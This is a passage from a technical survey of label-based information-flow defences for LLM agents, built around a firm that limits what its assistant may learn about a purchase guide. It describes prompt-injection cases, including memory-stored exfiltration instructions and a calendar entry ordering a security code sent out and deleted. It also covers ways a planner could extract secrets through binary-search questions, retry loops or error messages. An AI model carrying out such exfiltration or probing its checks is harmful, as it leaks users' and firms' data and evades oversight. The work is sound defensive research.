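*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires complete mediation, meaning that every request must be checked against the policy. Several components may share the checking if together they cover every route. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing a policy only at the final layer of tool calls can leave gaps. When the policy limits what a model may learn, the gaps are in the routes by which information reaches the model.

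The table lists the places in the order that data reach them. A "tool request" is a call that fetches something, and an "outgoing call" is a call that sends or changes something, though a single call can do both.

| Place | To stop prompt injection | To prevent leaks | To limit what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool request | Usually no check, since fetching changes nothing | The search terms may go only to parties allowed to read them | No check if the output gets one, but a refusal must not describe the data |
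| Tool output | Label by origin and hide untrusted parts | Label with the permitted readers | Label by subject and withhold whatever exceeds the clearance |
| Context assembly | Record the join of the integrity labels | Check only if the model's provider counts as an outsider | Check every part of the prompt against the clearance |
| Quarantined model | May read untrusted data, and its answer stays untrusted | May read secrets, and its answer keeps their label | Needs a clearance of its own, and its answer keeps the label of what it read |
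| Memory and caches | Store the integrity label with the data | Store the list of readers with the data | Check the label each time data return to a context |
| Sub-agents | Label the result with everything the sub-agent read | Also check what the sub-agent sends | Give each sub-agent a clearance and hide results above the parent's |
| Outgoing call | Require T for the call | Require that all recipients may read the data | Keep the label on data the model could later read back, and check the confirmation |
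| Final reply | Mark untrusted text as such | Check that the people who see the reply may read it | Let the user see hidden data, but keep them out of the next prompt |

Suppose an engineer who is allowed to read the purchase guide asks the alloy assistant to send the guide and a comparison of two alloys to a new colleague.

**Tool request.** The assistant's request to search the firm's documents comes from a trusted context and stays inside the firm, so none of the three aims gives a reason to block it. Tools that read and send in one step are harder to check. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to a chosen address. A check on the context's current label would allow this call, because the context contains nothing confidential yet. The APPA system works out the label the context would have after the call and checks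 that label before the tool runs.

**Tool output.** APPA checks again when a tool returns, before the result enters the context, in case the result is not what the tool declared. This would be a natural place to enforce a clearance, but the firm would have to change how APPA behaves there. APPA lets an agent read something in return for accepting a more restrictive label, which in effect lets the reader raise its own clearance. It also admits output from unlabelled tools as "unknown" and works out the label only when a later check needs it. That check can still stop an unsent email, but the model would already have read the purchase guide.

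In the example, the search returns the guide's title, location and text. FIDES can label each field separately, so the program can show the location and put the text in a variable. The title needs a label too, because a title like "Two signatures for orders over €5,000" would reveal the rule.

**Context assembly.** The program now builds the next prompt. By default, FIDES labels the standing instructions and the user's message as trusted and public. GAAP leaves the user's message unprotected, so Stanley and colleagues want users to write "given my age" instead of stating their age, which the interpreter can then look up without showing it to the model. The firm's engineers would need the same habit. Tool descriptions can also contain restricted knowledge. If the description of the ordering tool explains who must approve an order, the assistant learns the procedure without opening the guide.

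Some researchers have proposed giving a model's response a less restrictive label when an analysis finds that a message in the context did not influence the response. Costa and colleagues consider this compatible with their framework. The approach can help against injection and leaks, where the concern is what ends up in the response. It can't help with a clearance, because the program has already broken the clearance by sending the model a message it wasn't cleared to read.

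**Quarantined model.** The assistant asks the quarantined model whether the edition it has found is the current one. A defence against prompt injection allows this because the quarantined model has no tools. A limit on what a model may learn allows it only if the quarantined model has clearance H. The answer is then also labelled H and stays in a variable. Revealing even a yes or no to the planner would be an exception to the rule.

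**Memory and caches.** The variable holding the guide may remain after the task ends. *SPA* stores results with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each one. A description such as "purchase guide, current edition" is enough to find the document again, but one that summarised the guide would disclose its contents. Injected text can also persist in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a malicious document or website stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

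**Sub-agents.** The assistant could instead start a sub-agent to handle the guide. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a sub-agent can run in isolation, read untrusted data and return a labelled result that the parent can't open without raising its own label. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may use tools, subject to the same label checks. This design builds on LIO, an existing programming library for information-flow control. The paper mentions that LIO also supports a clearance for each process, which a limit on knowledge requires. APPA's sub-agents, called child branches, start with a copy of the parent's context and take on restrictive labels in the parent's place, so the parent can still act. But if the child runs the same model with clearance L, it has no more right to read the guide than the parent has.

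**Outgoing call.** The assistant calls the email tool with the colleague's address and the name of the variable, and the program inserts the text. Because the call is trusted and the colleague may read the guide, the email goes out without the model having read the document. If the colleague replies and quotes the guide, a label based on the sender would mark the reply as trusted and unrestricted. GAAP addresses this by logging what the agent has disclosed to each service and assuming that anything the service later returns may contain those data, unless an annotation on the tool rules that out. Applied to the firm's mail server, this would restrict the reply, along with many harmless emails if nobody wrote the annotations.

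Suppose the engineer also asked to see a paragraph of the guide. According to Costa and colleagues, a program can fill in a variable in the final reply without querying the model again, so the engineer can read the paragraph without the model reading it. The conversation history must keep the variable's name in place of the text, because the program will send that history to the model with the engineer's next message. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, while APPA checks whether the user may read them.

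### What counts as the reader

A clearance belongs to a reader, and "the model" could mean a single context, an agent that keeps notes between contexts, or the weights (the learned parameters), including those of later versions. Which of these holds the clearance determines whether a quarantined model may read restricted data and whether discarding a context removes knowledge of that data.

If the reader is a single context, the planner and the quarantined model are different readers even when both run on the same weights. The quarantined model may have clearance H and read the guide, provided its answers stay hidden from the planner. Discarding its context then ends its access, and only labelled outputs remain. This definition suits a test in which the agent must not see the answer key while it works, but another copy of the model may see the key to mark the agent's work.

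If the reader is an agent with memory, it includes every context that can pass information to another context through notes, summaries, stored variables or messages between sub-agents. A quarantined model may then read the guide only if all its output keeps the label H and the planner can never open that output. The firm would have to discard the context and also delete any unlabelled notes the agent wrote while the guide was in it.

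If the reader includes weights that a developer later trains on transcripts, the quarantined model's transcript matters as much as the planner's, because the guide could enter the next version of the model through either. Deleting the context doesn't prevent this if a log of it remains in the training data. The firm would have to make sure that the label stays on the transcript and that the developer excludes restricted transcripts from training, or send restricted data only to a separate model whose transcripts nobody uses for training. FIDES has no check for this, because it assumes the model is trustworthy. GAAP requires the user's permission before the data reach the provider, but it can't control what the provider does with them afterward.

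The materials firm worries about what its assistant could do over many tasks, so it should define the reader as the agent with its memory, not as a single context. It should count later model weights as part of the reader too, unless its contract with the provider rules out training on its transcripts. A company that writes tests also has reason to care about training, because an answer key in a transcript could spoil the test for the next model.

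### Labelling restricted knowledge as untrusted

As a shortcut, a firm that already runs a defence against prompt injection might label the purchase guide U and leave its code unchanged, since the code already hides anything with that label. In the version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested, the guide's text would then go into a variable instead of the context, and the assistant could still forward it by name. A planner that opens variables only when it has to would often not see the guide.

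But the planner can open the variable. If it calls `inspect` on the guide, the context's label changes to U and the assistant can no longer place orders, though it still learns the procedure.

The shortcut can also fail because of the order of events. If the assistant has already inspected the web page on alloys, its context is labelled U. The guide is now also labelled U, and U ⊑ U holds, so HIDE adds the guide directly to the context whenever a search returns it, even if the assistant didn't ask for it.

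Prudentia, the agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, makes both problems worse. It builds on FIDES and tries to reduce how often the agent needs human approval. When its planner opens one variable without the user's endorsement, Prudentia opens all of them, because the context has become untrusted and hiding the rest no longer helps the agent act. Opening the web page would therefore reveal the guide as well. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable. If the user agrees, the program relabels the content T and opens it. An engineer asked whether the firm's own purchase guide is trustworthy would correctly say yes, and the assistant would then receive the guide without its context becoming untrusted.

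The false label also causes trouble for the purchasing assistant, which is supposed to read the guide and act on it. If both assistants use the same labels, reading the guide would block the purchasing assistant's orders, and people would get used to approving them by hand.

The shortcut does work if the firm removes `inspect` and shows the planner no quarantined answers, since nothing labelled U can then reach the planner. But then the alloy assistant can't read the web page either. No setting of a single integrity label would let it read the page but not the guide, because both documents are now U. The firm can avoid all of these problems with a modest change to the code that compares the confidentiality half of the label, which FIDES already propagates, with a fixed clearance.

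### Errors, names and confirmations

A program can reveal something about restricted text through implicit flows even if it never sends that text to the model. Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that deliberately does not cover these flows.

To define it, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data that tools can read and change. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if all the unrestricted data in them are the same. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the tool calls in some part of a run that starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

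g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂.

Under this definition, if the agent made the same calls with different secrets, the unrestricted data would end up the same. The definition keeps the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. It also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. Noninterference would cover the choice of calls, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive in practice. It would essentially forbid an agent that may have read secrets from making any later call that might write unrestricted data.

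The observer in this definition is an outsider who watches the unrestricted data. When the aim is to limit what the planner knows, the planner is the observer. A planner that has received nothing above L has no restricted information to reveal through its choices, so the remaining leak is through the answers it gets from the program and the tools. Making those answers independent of restricted data is more realistic than constraining everything an informed agent does, but it makes the answers less helpful.

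Placeholders are one source of such information. In a worked example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks an agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. The program hides the channel names and message text, but the planner can count the placeholders, and it picks the channel whose list came back empty. This is harmless if the only concern is injection, but in the materials firm the same count could show how many approvals a purchase needed. Placeholder names can also contain information, because FIDES builds them from the tool and the field. In another example, the name of a placeholder for hotel reviews includes the hotel's name. A program that limits what the planner can learn would use random names and a single placeholder for a whole restricted list.

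Error messages can leak information too. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planner so that the planner can try something else. APPA also lists the steps that could clear the block, and Prudentia shows its planner the labels and policies in advance. This information helps an agent finish its task under an injection defence, but when the aim is to limit what the model may learn, it can reveal that a restricted document exists, like the "access denied" message mentioned earlier.

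GAAP and SPA have stronger protections here. GAAP gives the error from a blocked call the same label as the data that caused the block, so the model can't see the error without permission. Similarly, when a plan branches on a private value, GAAP gives that value's label to every step until the paths rejoin. SPA calls its planner once per request and never shows it whether the plan passed the checks, so the planner can't use repeated attempts to learn what the checks protect.

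Write confirmations create a similar problem. FIDES labels a tool's result with the labels of its arguments, so when the assistant emails the purchase guide, the confirmation is H. A clearance check hides it, and the planner can't determine whether the email was sent. In a sample plan from Stanley and colleagues, a quarantined model reads the confirmation, and the plan branches on that model's answer and notifies the user if sending failed. The materials firm could do the same, or have the program report the result directly to the engineer.

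Hiding a field also doesn't stop a planner from guessing it. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user asked for the price of a New Year's gift while all bank transaction descriptions were hidden. The planner found a single transaction dated 1 January and correctly reported its amount. Like the inference from invoices described earlier, this violates neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference.

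Labels on tool outputs also cannot remove what the model learned in training. If an engineer asks the alloy assistant to draft an order, the draft could therefore match the guide even though every check worked. The firm can roughly estimate how much the model can answer from training alone by asking it the same questions without documents or tools.

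## What theory says about endorsement and declassification

Strict noninterference would forbid the alloy assistant from learning even whether the firm's purchase guide is up to date. In an injection defence, it would forbid any email from influencing the agent's next action. Ordinary software routinely violates noninterference. For example, a login page that rejects a password reveals that the real one is different. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) note in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that realistic systems typically violate noninterference because they have to release some information in a controlled way.

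Designers therefore build in exceptions. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, changing U to T. Declassification lowers the confidentiality label, changing H to L, so more readers may receive the data. Both move data down the flow order, which the ordinary rules never allow, and researchers call both downgrading. Injection defences mostly need endorsement, because an agent that never lets outside text influence its actions can't do much, while limits on what a model may learn need declassification.

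### Four questions about an exception

An attacker may be able to use an exception to extract more than its designer intended. To compare the many definitions of safe release, Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort them by four questions. The materials firm would have to answer all four before letting its assistant learn anything about the purchase guide:

- What does the system release? It could be the answer to one question or a whole paragraph.
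- Who releases it? It could be the planner, an engineer or the office that wrote the guide.
- Where in the system does the release happen? It could be in one program that reviewers have checked, or in any tool that can open the guide.
- When may it happen? It could be once per task, or only after someone has approved an order.

A rule that covers only one of these is easy to get around. If the firm limits each release to a single word but doesn't limit the number of releases, the planner can still get the rest one word at a time.

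Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, define policies that cover what is declassified, where and when. They require that an attacker's knowledge increase only at explicit declassification steps, and only within the policy's limits. They assume an attacker who can watch public data change while the program runs, which suits an agent whose planner sees tool outputs one at a time.

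### Robust declassification

Robust declassification means that an attacker who interferes with a program learns no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers give a one-line program that violates it:

p := u × s.

Here s is secret, and the attacker can read p and change u, which starts at 0. An attacker who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 can read the secret. Four runs are enough to show that the attacker's interference causes the leak. When u = 0, the output is 0 whether the secret is 3 or 5, but when u = 1, the output is the secret itself.

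The same thing happens if a web page can influence which paragraph of a restricted document an agent emails to a supplier. FIDES prevents this by allowing consequential calls only from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing this rule without the rule against leaks corresponds to a form of robust declassification. The agent may then send secrets to people without permission to read them, but only when no outsider has influenced the decision, so the designer can assume that the release is intentional.

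Robustness puts no limit on the amount released. Kanniwadi and Myers give another program, in which s is secret and true or false, and the attacker controls u₁ and u₂, which both start at 0:

if s then p := u₁ else p := 1 − u₂.

An attacker who changes neither variable sees 0 if s is true and 1 if it is false. Watching alone reveals the whole secret, so interfering reveals nothing more, and the program is robust. By the same reasoning, a program that gave the alloy assistant the entire purchase guide at the start of every task would satisfy robust declassification.

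### Transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow

Endorsing data that contain secrets can also be dangerous. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob submit bids to a program they both trust, which endorses the bids, compares them and announces the winner. If the confidentiality label on both bids is so restrictive that neither bidder alone may read them, the flow rules allow data from Alice's bid to enter Bob's. Bob can then have the system set his bid to Alice's plus one and win at the lowest possible price without seeing her bid.

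The safe version gives each bid only its own bidder's confidentiality label. The rules then forbid copying Alice's bid into Bob's, because data labelled for Alice may not flow to a place labelled for Bob. In this case, a stricter confidentiality label made the program less secure.

Transparent endorsement prevents the attack by allowing a program to endorse a value only if its supplier could already read it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) introduced the property and showed that it is the dual of robust declassification. The paper argued that earlier definitions had missed the danger of endorsing confidential information.

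Language models make this attack easier because an outsider can describe the calculation in plain words. Suppose the firm's purchasing assistant collects quotes from two suppliers, and one supplier writes that its price is "one euro below the lowest other quote in this mailbox". A quarantined model that reads both emails to extract the prices may well calculate that price. An exception that accepts any number as a price would endorse the result. Transparent endorsement would forbid this because the supplier could not read its rival's quote.

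Kanniwadi and Myers use "mauling" to mean changing data as a function of other data, which the attacker may not be able to see. A program satisfies nonmalleable information flow if an attacker who can maul is no more powerful than one who can only supply their own values. Their paper defines each of these properties by describing a weakened attacker. A program has the property if every real attack is equivalent to one the weakened attacker could carry out.

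| Property | May the weakened attacker change untrusted data? | May the weakened attacker read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, with values of his own | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, with values of his own | Yes |

Under the 2017 paper's definitions, nonmalleable information flow implies the other two properties that allow exceptions. Under the 2026 definitions, robust declassification instead implies nonmalleable information flow, because an attacker who changes nothing is a special case of one who supplies his own values. Anyone who claims that an agent has one of these properties therefore has to say which definition they are using.

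The definitions also differ on harmless exceptions. If the auction program endorsed the mauled bids but always returned 0, it would satisfy the newer definition, because nobody could gain from the endorsement, but violate the older one, which counts the endorsement itself as an event. The newer definition better describes what an attacker can achieve, but a firm reviewing its logs would probably want to know about the endorsement, because a later change to the program could make it harmful.

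### Chains of endorsements

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examine what happens when one exception leads to another. They define the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and endorsement is an explicit instruction. In one example, an agent reads a stranger's email, classifies it and uses the category as the subject line of a reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subject lines, so the program must endorse the category.

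Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement in their language never weakens confidentiality. Endorsing a value labelled (U, H) makes it (T, H), not (T, L). If an engineer vouched for the purchase guide, that would not make it readable to the alloy assistant, provided the program checks integrity and confidentiality separately. The same proof works with integrity and confidentiality swapped, so a declassification instruction could lower confidentiality without making untrusted data trusted.

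The language also limits endorsements in code that a model writes. An endorsed value can't be more trustworthy than the context in which the endorsement runs. If an attacker's email leads the agent to write and run code containing an endorsement, the endorsement has no effect because the code runs in an untrusted context.

This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text by mistake. Code generated from that text then runs in a trusted context, so its own endorsements take effect. To prevent these further endorsements, Garby and colleagues propose what they call robust endorsement. The program adds a mark, E, to every value it endorses, and anything derived from that value inherits the mark. The program cannot endorse a value that already has the mark, and it doesn't accept endorsement instructions in model-written code. Transparent endorsement is a separate rule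 about whether the supplier could read the value.

Garby and colleagues have not yet been able to define precisely what robust endorsement guarantees. Two programs can produce the same result with the same label even though, in one of them, untrusted data decide whether a second endorsement happens. A definition based only on results can't distinguish the two programs.

A similar mark on declassified answers would stop a program from using one release to justify another, but a planner could still ask ten separate questions about the purchase guide and combine the answers.

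### Answers of limited size

An exception is easier to accept when the answer is short. FIDES can add a type to each label, ordered by how much information a value of that type can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text.

The label then has the form (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. The join works on each part separately, as it does for integrity and confidentiality.

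When the planner calls `query_llm`, it specifies the format of the answer, and the program restricts the quarantined model's output to that format. A policy can then let a consequential action use an answer labelled ((U, L), yes/no) but not one labelled ((U, L), free text). If the question is whether an email requests a meeting, the email's author can influence the answer but can't use it to send the planner an instruction.

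The answer may still be wrong, since text in the email can manipulate the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues also left the format restriction out of their tests because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks.

Garby and colleagues object that, when a policy admits short values automatically, nobody can tell from a given run whether a value was an intended exception or a real leak. In their alternative, the program endorses a copy of the answer, compares the copy with a fixed list and uses it only if it matches. Otherwise the program keeps the untrusted original. The endorsement has to come before the comparison, because branching on the untrusted original would make the context untrusted and the endorsement useless. The list also has to be fixed in advance, so that with n entries one answer can carry at most log₂ n bits of the outsider's choice, though they have not yet proved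 this bound formally.

FIDES lets the planner choose the answer format, which is reasonable when the planner is trusted and the outsider is the threat. If the firm wants to limit what the planner learns, it would have to set the formats itself, because the planner could otherwise specify a list of a million entries and still receive an answer of the type "fixed list".

### Adding up the answers

Several short answers can carry as much information as a long one. If k answers have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ options, together they can distinguish up to n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ cases, which is log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ bits.

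| Answers received | Cases they can distinguish | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from a list of eight | 8 | 3 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Twenty choices from a list of eight | 2⁶⁰, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| A text of 100 characters from a 32-character alphabet | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 |

The danger of twenty yes/no answers depends on who controls them and what they are about. Suppose an outsider controls the answers, but a trusted planner wrote a plan with twenty yes/no branches before any of them arrived. The outsider can choose among as many as 1,048,576 paths through the plan. Every path contains only steps the planner wrote, so the outsider can do no more harm than the worst path allows. For example, if every path either schedules an unnecessary meeting or does nothing, the worst the outsider can do is schedule that meeting.

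Even a one-bit answer can be unsafe if one of the actions it can trigger is harmful. In a banking task that Costa and colleagues describe, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. An outsider who can cause a "yes" can trigger the change, though he can't use the answer to choose the new password. The designer therefore has to check what each answer can trigger as well as how long it is. This is harder in FIDES than in a system that writes the whole plan first, because the FIDES planner chooses each step after seeing the previous answer, so the designer has no complete list of paths to check.

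When the model chooses the questions, a series of yes/no answers can reveal restricted data in full. Suppose the purchase guide sets an order limit above which a director must sign, and the limit is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,048,576. The alloy assistant asks whether it is above €524,288, then halves the remaining range with each further question. A rule that allows yes/no answers would approve every one of them, but after twenty the assistant knows the exact limit, and that disclosure is the harm, whatever the assistant does next.

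The firm therefore needs a running total. If B is the most it will release, in bits, the program should answer a question with n options only if

bits already released + log₂ n ≤ B.

With B = 8, the assistant could narrow the range from 1,048,576 possible limits to no fewer than 4,096. The type lattice can't keep this total, because the join of two yes/no types is again yes/no. Joining labels records the broadest type of answer the planner has received but not the number of answers, so the program needs a separate counter.

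The firm has to attach that counter to the reader whose knowledge it wants to limit. If the reader is an agent with memory, starting a new context or a sub-agent must not reset the total. Refusals and errors also have to count toward the total. Garby and colleagues describe a leak through refusals in CaMeL, which runs its label checks inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, so a program that keeps retrying can extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

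Bits are only a rough measure of harm. If the firm most wants to hide that nobody checks small orders, a single "yes" reveals it. A limit on total bits restricts how much the assistant can learn, but someone still has to decide which questions are acceptable.

### Who may approve a release

FIDES treats a trusted context as sufficient evidence that a release is intentional. This works when the planner represents the user and the only concern is that an outsider might have influenced it. But the label T doesn't indicate whether the planner itself should have the data. If the planner is the reader whose knowledge the firm wants to limit, it must not approve its own access.

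A separate component, the declassifier, has to decide. It needs clearance H because it has to read the data. The planner must not be able to change the declassifier's rules or choose its answer formats.

Robust declassification suggests how to design the declassifier if the planner is treated as the attacker. In the program p := u × s, u then stands for the planner's question and s for the purchase guide. The planner should learn no more by choosing questions than it would from answers to questions that someone else chose. The simplest way to ensure this is for the firm to write a few questions in advance and give the planner all the answers at the start of each task.

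For example, the firm could release whether the guide is current, whether the ordering system is open and which of four offices handles enquiries. These answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases, or four bits, and asking again reveals nothing more. The total grows only when the answers change, such as when a new edition of the guide comes out. But the assistant can't ask questions that the firm didn't foresee.

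Kanniwadi and Myers extend their definitions to systems whose participants don't trust one another, and they test security separately for each combination of powers an attacker might have. An agent with both protections needs a similar approach. The designer should check the exceptions first with an outsider as the attacker, then with the planner as the attacker.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a mechanism that lets a person, in some cases, approve having an agent send sensitive data to a recipient without the right clearance. The approval covers a specific sender, recipient, piece of data and set of labels, and it can be used only once. The original data keep their labels. The system that hosts the agent, not the model, determines who the recipient is and how far to trust it. Labels also stay with data passed to a child process, so an agent can't get around the rule that way.

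The firm could adapt this by treating the assistant's context as the recipient. An approval would then have a longer effect than it does for an email, because the released text stays in the context. The approver would have to specify when the text must leave the context and what should happen to anything the assistant wrote while the text was there.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a general rule for keeping such decisions outside the model. An action may proceed only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. The model may suggest actions, but its judgement can't add permissions. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status that Ben reported. Both influenced the update, so both need permission to make it.

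If the firm applied this rule to releases and counted the planner as an influence, the planner's request for the guide would fail even when an engineer with permission had asked for the guide. A release would need a request that the planner had not shaped. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also distinguish consent from permission. Ava may agree to an action without having the authority to permit it. Similarly, the engineer can confirm that a task needs the guide, but the office that owns the guide decides whether the assistant may read it.

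The user's authority is easier to rely on when defending against injection than when limiting what a model may learn. Garby and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent has to endorse an account number, which is too long to come from a fixed list, so there is no useful limit on the size of what it endorses. Endorsing the number is still legitimate because the user chose to trust the file. An engineer can choose to trust the firm's own bills, but can't decide on the firm's behalf what the assistant may know.

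### Programs, people and models as declassifiers

A fixed program is the easiest declassifier to check. It can read the edition date from a structured record, compare it with today's date and return yes or no. Reviewers can examine every possible output, and instructions in the guide's text have no effect on the program. A fixed program works poorly on free text because it doesn't process meaning. If it removes all amounts in euros, it will still release the sentence "anything costing more than a new laptop needs the director's signature".

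A human reviewer would notice that sentence, but people make other mistakes. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests cause confirmation fatigue and expose reviewers to social engineering. The reviewer has to see the exact text that the assistant would receive, because a summary written by the planner could omit the part that matters. The system also has to ask the reviewer whether the assistant may read the text, whereas Prudentia asks whether the text is trustworthy.

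A redacting model can rewrite a whole page and remove indirect descriptions that a fixed program would miss. It needs clearance H and should have no tools. But instructions in the page may manipulate it, and its free-text output can carry far more than a few bits of information. It might also paraphrase a restricted rule instead of removing it. If the redactor and the planner are copies of the same model, the firm is relying on one copy to restrict what the other learns, which is a concern if the firm doubts the model's aims.

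Even a very capable redacting model may lack the information it needs. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a related result about authorisation. In their example, a model receives the same text in two runs, but the person who wrote it has permission for an action in only one of them. A deterministic rule that uses only the model's input must give the same answer in both runs, so it gets one of them wrong. Similarly, a redacting model can't determine from a sentence alone whether the firm has restricted it or which related facts the planner already has. The surrounding system has to supply the labels and the release history.

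The firm could use different kinds of declassifier for different material. A fixed program could handle routine answers, and a redacting model could prepare longer passages for a human reviewer. The model would save the reviewer work but would have no authority to release anything.

### Restricted facts from permitted answers

All three kinds of declassifier can fail when they judge each release separately. Suppose the alloy assistant receives three facts on different days: finance handles questions about delayed orders, an order for €4,900 went through immediately, and an order for €5,100 waited for finance. A reviewer might reasonably approve each one, but together they suggest that finance must approve orders above a limit between €4,900 and €5,100.

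As with the invoices in the earlier example, labels do not detect this. Zhang's threat model includes attackers who persuade an agent to combine actions that each look plausible but are dangerous together. Facts can also be dangerous in combination, so a declassifier has to evaluate a new fact together with everything the reader has already received, including unrestricted documents.

For structured data, the firm can make this precise by tracking which values remain possible. Suppose the order limit is one of sixteen values, from €1,000 to €16,000 in steps of €1,000, and the firm wants at least four to remain possible. The assistant asks whether the limit is €3,000 or less. A "yes" would leave three possible values and a "no" would leave thirteen.

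The declassifier must not look up the true answer before deciding whether to reply. If it refused only when the answer was "yes", the refusal would reveal the answer. It has to refuse whenever even one answer to the question would leave fewer than four possibilities. The assistant could still ask whether the limit is above €8,000, which leaves eight possibilities either way, and then ask one more question that halves them to four. After that, the declassifier would refuse every question that could narrow the range further.

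This method depends on knowing what the reader already knows. If the model learned in training that firms of this kind usually set the limit at €5,000 or €10,000, two careful answers may be enough to reveal the limit. For ordinary text, nobody can list all the possibilities, so a reviewer has to check the release history and judge what the answers reveal in combination, and will miss some inferences.

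### Which release rules carry over

Some rules for exceptions work equally well for both purposes, but those that rely on the planner's good faith do not.

| Rule in an injection defence | In a limit on what a model may learn |
|---|---|
| Every exception is an explicit step that reviewers can find | Keep |
| Endorsing data leaves their confidentiality label unchanged | Keep |
| Code written by the model may not create exceptions | Keep, and extend to questions and answer formats |
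| A release from a trusted context counts as intentional | Require approval from a cleared component that the planner does not control |
| The policy may accept any yes/no answer | Count all answers towards a total for the reader |
| The user may vouch for the data | Ask whoever has authority over what the model may know |

Explicit exceptions also make programs easier to review. Kanniwadi and Myers show that if a program passes their type system's checks, a reviewer needs to consider only what an attacker can do at the endorsement and declassification steps. They prove this for a small conventional programming language. The result could apply to an agent that writes its plan as code in such a language, but it does not cover a planner that chooses each step in free text.

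Endorsement can also affect declassification. If the firm endorses a short answer from a web page and the assistant can choose its own questions, the page's author may influence what the assistant asks the declassifier next. The author can use up the total on useless questions or direct them towards the most sensitive part of the guide. Releasing a fixed set of answers at the start of each task prevents both, because neither the author nor the assistant can change what the declassifier releases.

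## Experiments on label-based defences against prompt injection

Several of the designs described so far have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. In these tests, label checks stop nearly every planted attack, but they also keep the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo simulates four environments in which an agent works for a user: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. The attacker hides instructions for an injection task in data the agent reads while working on a user task.

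*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the workspace. The user asks how many appointments there are on 15 May. One calendar entry contains an instruction for the agent to send a security code from the user's mailbox to an outside address before answering, and then to delete the email that contained the code.

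The benchmark has two scores. Task completion is the share of user tasks the agent finishes correctly, and attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Small programs written for each task check both outcomes.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so anyone testing a label-based defence has to add them. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it. For example, one attack through an email body makes all email bodies untrusted. This rule gives a clear baseline, but it derives the labels from the list of attacks. A firm labelling its own data has no such list, and an attack through a field it had wrongly marked as trusted would pass the checks.

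### FIDES with policies on and off

Costa and colleagues compared three planners that differ in how much tool output they show the model. The Basic planner puts all of it in the context. Variable Passing hides untrusted output and gives the model no way to open it. FIDES also hides untrusted output, but lets the model open it or query a quarantined model about it. They tested each planner with and without the policy checks on tool calls.

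The attack, called Tool Knowledge, assumes that the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The attack counts below are for GPT-4o, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand. Task completion is measured without attacks and averaged over the four environments with equal weight.

| Planner | Policies | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
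| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Variable Passing | Off | 0 | 46.5% | 18.1% |
| Variable Passing | On | 0 | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

When FIDES hid text but did not enforce policies, it blocked attacks about as well as Tool Filter, the best filter in the comparison. Tool Filter, which asks the model at the start to discard every tool the task doesn't need, let 20 attacks through. FIDES let 21 through because its planner could still open an untrusted variable and then continue.

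With policies on for both planners, FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the Basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The paper's summary gives these differences as percentages. Compared with an undefended agent, however, FIDES lowers completion from about 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and to 61% with o1.

The travel environment was an exception to the average, where the Basic planner with policies completed 73% of tasks with GPT-4o and FIDES only 41%. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they leak nothing, so hiding text brought no benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. With o1, the gap shrank to 75% against 68%.

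A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on data it has retrieved. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions inside, but it loses permission to make payments once it has read the file. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. A user who wrote the file would probably disagree, which is why designers add endorsement.

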